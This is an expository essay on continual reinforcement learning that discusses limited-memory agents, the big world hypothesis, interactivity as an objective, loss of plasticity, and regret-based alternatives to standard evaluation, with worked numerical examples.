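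A small memory isn't enough to make tracking worthwhile, though. Suppose a coin toss picked the season each day. The agent would be just as small and the two pricing rules just as hard to store, but today's price would give no information about tomorrow's. Settling at 60 would still give an error of 400, while a learning rate of 0.26 would give about 475. Tracking helps only when what matters now will probably keep mattering for a while, a condition Kumar and colleagues include in their argument.

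### Regret that never vanishes

The usual theory treats learning as finding out a fixed unknown quantity, which Kumar and colleagues call the *learning target*. They consider an ideal predictor with unlimited memory. If the target contains $\mathbb{H}$ units of information, the predictor's average loss over $T$ predictions from not knowing the target at the start is at most $\mathbb{H}/T$, measured in the same units. For a target of a million units, the loss is at most 0.01 per prediction after 100 million predictions. As $T$ grows, this loss shrinks to zero and the predictor has in effect finished learning.

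That guarantee does not apply if the agent's memory is too small for the target. Kumar and colleagues' simplest example is a stream of 0s and 1s in which each bit differs from the previous one with a fixed, unknown probability $p$. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. Suppose $p$ is either 0.1 or 0.7, with equal probability.

- With unlimited memory, the agent learns $p$. It predicts a repeat if $p$ is 0.1 and a change if $p$ is 0.7, so it is right 90% or 70% of the time, which averages 80%.
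- With one bit of memory, the agent can store the last bit but has no room for an estimate of $p$. Without using randomness, the best it can do is to predict a repeat every time. It is right 90% or 30% of the time, which averages 60%.

Randomizing what the agent stores can raise the second figure to about 62%, but most of the gap is permanent, even though $p$ never changes. The rule "predict a repeat" never changes either, so whether the agent is still learning depends on the agent basis. If the basis consists of one agent that always predicts 0 and another that always predicts 1, the agent never settles on either. Kumar and colleagues accept that their notion of a learning target is also a matter of interpretation.

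A limited agent can lose useful information through *forgetting*, which means discarding something it knew, or *implasticity*, which means failing to take in something new. Kumar and colleagues count either as an error only if the information would have improved a later prediction and the agent doesn't get it again in time. They calculated both errors for an agent that tracks a randomly drifting value. Over most of the range of learning rates, a higher rate increases forgetting and reduces implasticity. The best rate falls as the drift slows. With the noise level they used, it is about 0.59 if the value keeps 90% of its distance from the average at each step, and 0.25 if it keeps 99%. They also proved that the best rate doesn't depend on how much the agent can remember.

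In many experiments, researchers instead test an agent on its old tasks and count any decline as a failure. By Kumar and colleagues' standard, forgetting a task does no harm if the task will never return, and little harm if it will return but the agent can relearn it quickly.

### The big world hypothesis

Giving an agent more memory can sometimes remove the need for continual learning. If the electricity agent had room for one more number and a way to tell the seasons apart, its problem would no longer be continual. If every case were like this, continual learning would be needed only until computers had enough memory.

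Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's *big world hypothesis* (2024) says that in many decision problems, the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Bigger computers might not change this if the environment also becomes more complicated. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) analyses a decision-maker with limited memory that has to learn which of many possible states the world is in. If memory grows faster than the world's complexity, the loss from having limited memory approaches zero. If memory grows no faster than complexity, the decision-maker effectively ignores almost all the possible states in the end, whatever method it uses to update its memory. Under one further assumption, performance eventually gets worse as memory and complexity both grow.

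*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the *platonic representation hypothesis* of Huh and colleagues, which holds that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. If this is true, a large enough network might learn that model once and apply it everywhere, but if the world is too big for that, the agent has to keep deciding what to remember.

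The disagreement is about how far the useful part of the world can be compressed. The thermostat in the unchanging building is much smaller than the universe, yet it can store everything that affects its reward. The big world hypothesis is therefore more plausible for a household robot than for a thermostat, and no general argument settles it for all problems. Sutton and Javed are betting on the hypothesis, and in July 2026 they left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab, which aims to build an agent that learns continuously on about 20 watts of power (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

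### The agent as a program inside its environment

A limit on memory or computation can seem arbitrary, because the researcher chooses it. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) add that such limits are hard to measure and conflict with scaling up, which has been a major source of progress in machine learning. They instead treat the agent as a program that the environment runs, so the limit follows from the agent's place inside the environment.

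Their environment can carry out any computation, and each small part of it changes according to the same local rule. Conway's Game of Life is an example. It is an infinite grid of black and white cells, in which a cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. People have built working computers out of patterns in this grid. An agent in such a world is a pattern in a finite region. The cells at the region's edge carry its observations and actions, and the cells inside hold its memory.

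Lewandowski and colleagues prove that this agent faces a partially observable MDP with infinitely many states. Its region is finite, so there are some behaviours it can't produce, however large it is. This alone doesn't give it a reason to keep learning, because a thermostat built as a pattern in the Game of Life could still find an optimal policy and stop learning.

The reason comes from a new objective, *interactivity*. Let $b$ stand for the agent's observations and actions, and let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. The interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

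$$K(b_{\text{future}}) - K(b_{\text{future}} \mid b_{\text{past}}),$$

where the second term is the length of the shortest program that outputs the future behaviour when it has the past behaviour as input. If an agent repeats one action forever in an unchanging world, both terms are small. If it tosses coins, both are large, because the past doesn't help to predict the next toss. Interactivity is high only when the future is complicated but the past makes it much easier to describe. If the future takes 1,000 bits to describe without the past and 300 bits with it, the interactivity is 700 bits.

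No program can compute $K$ in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues approximate it with prediction errors. The agent predicts its own future behaviour with two copies of one predictor, one frozen and one that keeps learning as the behaviour unfolds. Interactivity is then the total squared error of the frozen copy minus that of the learning copy. In the electricity example, a copy frozen at the end of summer will be wrong all winter, while the learning copy soon adjusts.

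They then argue that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the difference is zero. If the policy stops changing, they argue, it produces regular behaviour that the predictor could eventually learn completely. This second argument seems weaker, because a small predictor may never fully learn a complicated but fixed pattern, just as the electricity agent never learns both seasons. The learning copy could therefore keep its advantage.

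The need to learn is mostly built into the objective. The result shows that one can construct a problem in which every finite agent has to keep learning, but not that a robot whose task is to keep a house clean faces such a problem.

### Deep linear and nonlinear networks

Lewandowski and colleagues built a test of interactivity that needs no outside environment. The agent observes only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers. At each step it simulates its next ten actions, compares the errors of the frozen and learning predictors, and adjusts its policy to widen the difference. It then takes an action and updates the real predictor. To score well, it has to keep producing behaviour that it can't yet predict but can learn to predict.

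They compared two kinds of policy network. One used ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component that replaces negative values with zero. The other was a *deep linear* network, which has several layers but no nonlinear units. The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable structure. The deep linear network sustained its interactivity by producing slowly changing waves, which a linear predictor can follow over short stretches but not long ones. Making this network wider helped slightly, and making it deeper helped a lot.

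Before its output is normalized, a deep linear network can compute only linear functions, however many layers it has, so its advantage must come from being easier to train rather than from representing more functions. The test may also favour it, because the predictor was linear in every case. The networks had at most four layers, but training them through ten simulated steps is like training a network with up to 40 layers, and Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting instability could explain part of the difference. The experiment is therefore a reason for caution about this way of training nonlinear networks, but only weak evidence about nonlinear networks in general.

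The collapse resembles loss of plasticity, a trained network's declining ability to learn. Meinert and colleagues distinguish it from catastrophic forgetting and from a temporary drop in old skills that later recover. It also differs from the implasticity in the tracking examples, where an ideal agent has to pass up some information because its memory is small. A network that loses plasticity learns badly even when it has spare capacity. In the 2025 edition of their monograph, Kumar and colleagues report that this loss makes networks trained step by step on changing data do worse than one would hope, and that larger networks keep more of their plasticity. A common remedy in industry is to discard the network regularly and train a new one on recent data, for example every month on the previous twelve months. This works, but it wastes the computation that went into the old network. Lewandowski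 and colleagues cite earlier work in which linear networks avoided the problem, which fits their own result. There is good evidence that standard networks can lose plasticity, but a single collapse can have other causes, and the experiment by Lewandowski and colleagues doesn't distinguish between them.

### Four habits of evaluation

The standard way to test a reinforcement learning agent is to train it, freeze it, and measure the frozen policy's performance. If we freeze the tracking agent from the electricity example at the end of a winter, its prediction stays near 80, and its average squared error over the next year is about 815. The agent that settled at 60 has an error of 400. The test therefore wrongly ranks the settled agent higher, since the tracking agent's error is only 35 when it keeps learning.

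Bowling and Elelimy argue that this kind of mistake has deep roots. They identify four habits that work against continual learning:

- **Modelling the environment as an MDP.** Their target is less the MDP itself than the assumptions that come with it, above all that the agent can always get back to earlier states. Moving to partially observable MDPs doesn't help if the same assumptions come along.
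- **Aiming for an optimal policy.** They call policies and value functions *artifacts*, meaning records of what the agent has learned that don't depend on time. If one fixed artifact is optimal, learning can end.
- **Scoring by expected return.** To estimate an expected total, one has to repeat the run from similar starting points, or assume that the starting point doesn't matter. An agent with one life can do neither.
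- **Testing on episodic benchmarks.** Many popular test environments restart by design, and researchers often cut naturally endless ones, such as Minecraft, into episodes.

The habits support each other. A researcher who wants an optimal policy needs an environment that has one, which suggests using an MDP. The researcher also needs a benchmark where agents can find that policy, which suggests using episodes. Bowling and Elelimy say that well-known successes also fit this pattern, including AlphaGo and Bowling's own poker program, DeepStack.

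Their objection to artifacts is convincing, and the electricity example supports it. Their objection to MDPs is less convincing, because the rule for testing the path that opens and closes is a fixed policy if policies can use the whole history. Their objection to expected return applies to a deployed agent but not to most research, where the experimenter can start many copies of a simulated world and run an agent for one lifetime in each.

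### Regret for a change of policy

Bowling and Elelimy's replacement starts from the same environment as Abel and colleagues, an arbitrary function of the history and the latest action. They drop the separation between training and testing, treating all past experience as training and all future experience as the test. They judge the agent by how it behaves in response to its experience.

After each history $h_t$, the agent in effect faces a new environment, made up of everything that could still happen. A good agent should be well adapted to the environments it actually reaches. To measure this, Bowling and Elelimy ask whether the agent would have done better in those environments with some systematic change to its policy, which they call a *deviation*. One example is "whatever policy you were going to use, always go instead".

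Let $\sigma$ be the agent's learning rule, which picks a policy after each history, and let $\phi$ be a deviation, which turns each policy into another. Then $\phi(\sigma)$ is the learning rule with the change applied to every policy it picks. The regret for not having made the change is

$$\rho_T(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma^{\,i-t} r_i \,\Big|\, \phi(\sigma), h_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma^{\,i-t} r_i \,\Big|\, \sigma, h_t\Big]\Big).$$

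At each step, given the agent's actual history so far, we calculate the discounted reward it could expect over the next $H$ steps if it made the change from then on, and subtract the reward it could expect if it carried on as before. We then average these differences over the run. $H$ is large enough that later rewards have almost no weight.

An agent is *hindsight rational* with respect to a set of deviations if its regret for each deviation approaches zero in every environment. In the simplest set, each deviation replaces the agent's choices with one fixed policy.

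In the two-state example with $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that always takes has an expected discounted return of 10 from A, while always going would give it 14.2. Its regret is 4.2 at every step, so its average regret stays at 4.2. An agent that takes for a million steps and then always goes has an average regret of about 0.42 after ten million steps, and the average keeps falling towards zero.

### Testing the replies to three objections

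The formula needs the reward from a changed policy that the agent didn't follow, and nobody can observe that reward. Bowling and Elelimy reply that one can estimate it from what the agent did, provided the agent acts randomly enough to sometimes make the choices the changed policy would have made. The estimate gives extra weight to the stretches in which the agent acted as that policy would have, in proportion to how unlikely that was. It is correct on average and has bounded variance.

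However, the reply works well only for small changes of policy, because the bound can be enormous for large ones. Suppose an agent in A goes only 10% of the time, and the deviation is "always go". A 20-step stretch contains ten choices in A, so the agent goes every time with a probability of one in ten billion, and a stretch in which it does so gets a weight of ten billion. A run of a million steps would almost certainly contain no such stretch. If the deviation only raises the probability of going from 10% to 11%, no stretch of ten choices gets a weight above 2.6.

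*A different policy would have led to different situations.* An agent that had always gone would have a different history, so it seems odd to evaluate "always go" along the history of an agent that took. Bowling and Elelimy accept that their measure leaves out this effect. They ask only whether the agent would have preferred the change in the situations it actually met, and they point out that some established methods for learning from another policy's data do the same. Another measure, *policy regret*, includes the effect, but it requires knowing what would have happened over the agent's whole life under the other policy.

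This is a reasonable answer when the effects of an action fade within $H$ steps. The formula evaluates the changed policy over those steps, so it gives "go" full credit for the trip to B. It misses benefits that take longer to arrive and, more seriously, does not count irreversible mistakes once the agent has made them.

*The measure doesn't rank agents.* Bowling and Elelimy call this a fair objection. Two agents in the same environment meet different situations, so their regrets measure different things. They think a partial ranking may be possible and acknowledge that leaderboards may still need expected discounted return.

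The concession is larger than it sounds. Add the action "leave", which leads to the trap at C, to the two-state example, and compare three agents by their worst regret for any fixed policy:

| Agent | Reward per step | Long-run regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves at the first step | 0 | 0 |
| Always takes | 1 | 4.2 |
| Always goes | 1.5 | 0 |

The agent in the trap has no regret because no policy could help it any more. By this measure it is as good as the best agent and better than one that earns 1 per step. This has some merit, since an agent that can't start over can't know in advance whether "leave" leads to a trap or to high reward, and it seems unfair to penalize it forever for one unlucky experiment. But the measure also assigns no regret to a trapped agent that had every reason to expect the trap.

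An agent can also have low regret in one environment without adapting. Suppose the path to B opens and closes at random every thousand steps or so, and an agent always takes and never goes. Always going would gain it 4.2 while the path is open but lose it 10 while the path is closed, and no fixed probability of going does better on average than never going. The agent therefore has no regret relative to any fixed policy, although it never learns anything and earns less than the testing rule would.

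A richer set of deviations would expose it, for example one whose policies could depend on how long ago the last trip failed. So the choice of deviations matters in the same way as the choice of agent basis. Bowling and Elelimy's claim that hindsight rationality requires continual learning depends on requiring regret to vanish in *every* environment. Only a proof could show that an agent meets this requirement, since no finite set of experiments can cover every environment.

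### The case for keeping MDPs

The strongest reason to keep MDPs is that they support guarantees about reward. Wang's algorithm can stop after a known number of steps with a near-optimal policy. Cheung and colleagues can bound an agent's losses when the rules drift by a limited amount. Both results need the kind of reachability assumption that Bowling and Elelimy want to drop. Because of traps such as C, a guarantee that covers every environment must be weaker.

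MDPs are also less restrictive than they look. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* points out that one can always define the state as the entire history, which makes any environment Markov. This state may be far too large to use, and it never recurs, like a state that includes the time. But researchers can say which simplification they are making, such as assuming a small number of hidden regimes, and check whether it fits.

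The other advantage is a common score. Kumar and colleagues propose average return under a fixed computing limit, and argue that it already accounts for forgetting, plasticity and transfer, which researchers measure separately, to the extent that each affects future reward. This score ranks the three agents in the table correctly. When the running average never settles, they use the lowest level it keeps returning to. For the path whose open and closed periods kept getting ten times longer, an agent that always acted optimally would score about 1.05.

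Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that average return doesn't penalize a slow start, but they expect this to matter less in continual problems. In one of their examples, the agent picks one of two biased coins to toss, and at random times a new coin with an unknown bias replaces an old one. An agent that is slow to judge new coins loses reward after every replacement, which lowers its average. Average return therefore penalizes repeated slow learning, but not a single slow start.

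A good average also doesn't show how the agent achieved it. Meinert and colleagues warn that a high total over several tasks doesn't show that one agent has all the abilities a long deployment requires. For instance, an agent can look stable because it stores all its past experience or adds a new network for every task, but then its memory and computation keep growing. Kumar and colleagues' computing limit rules out most of these methods if the experimenter enforces it.

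In a simulator, an experimenter can run each agent through hundreds of lifetimes with the same computing budget and compare the averages. The operator of a single data centre can't rerun last winter with a different cooling agent. But if the agent acts with some randomness, the operator can estimate from one run whether slightly more or less cooling would have been better in the conditions the agent met.
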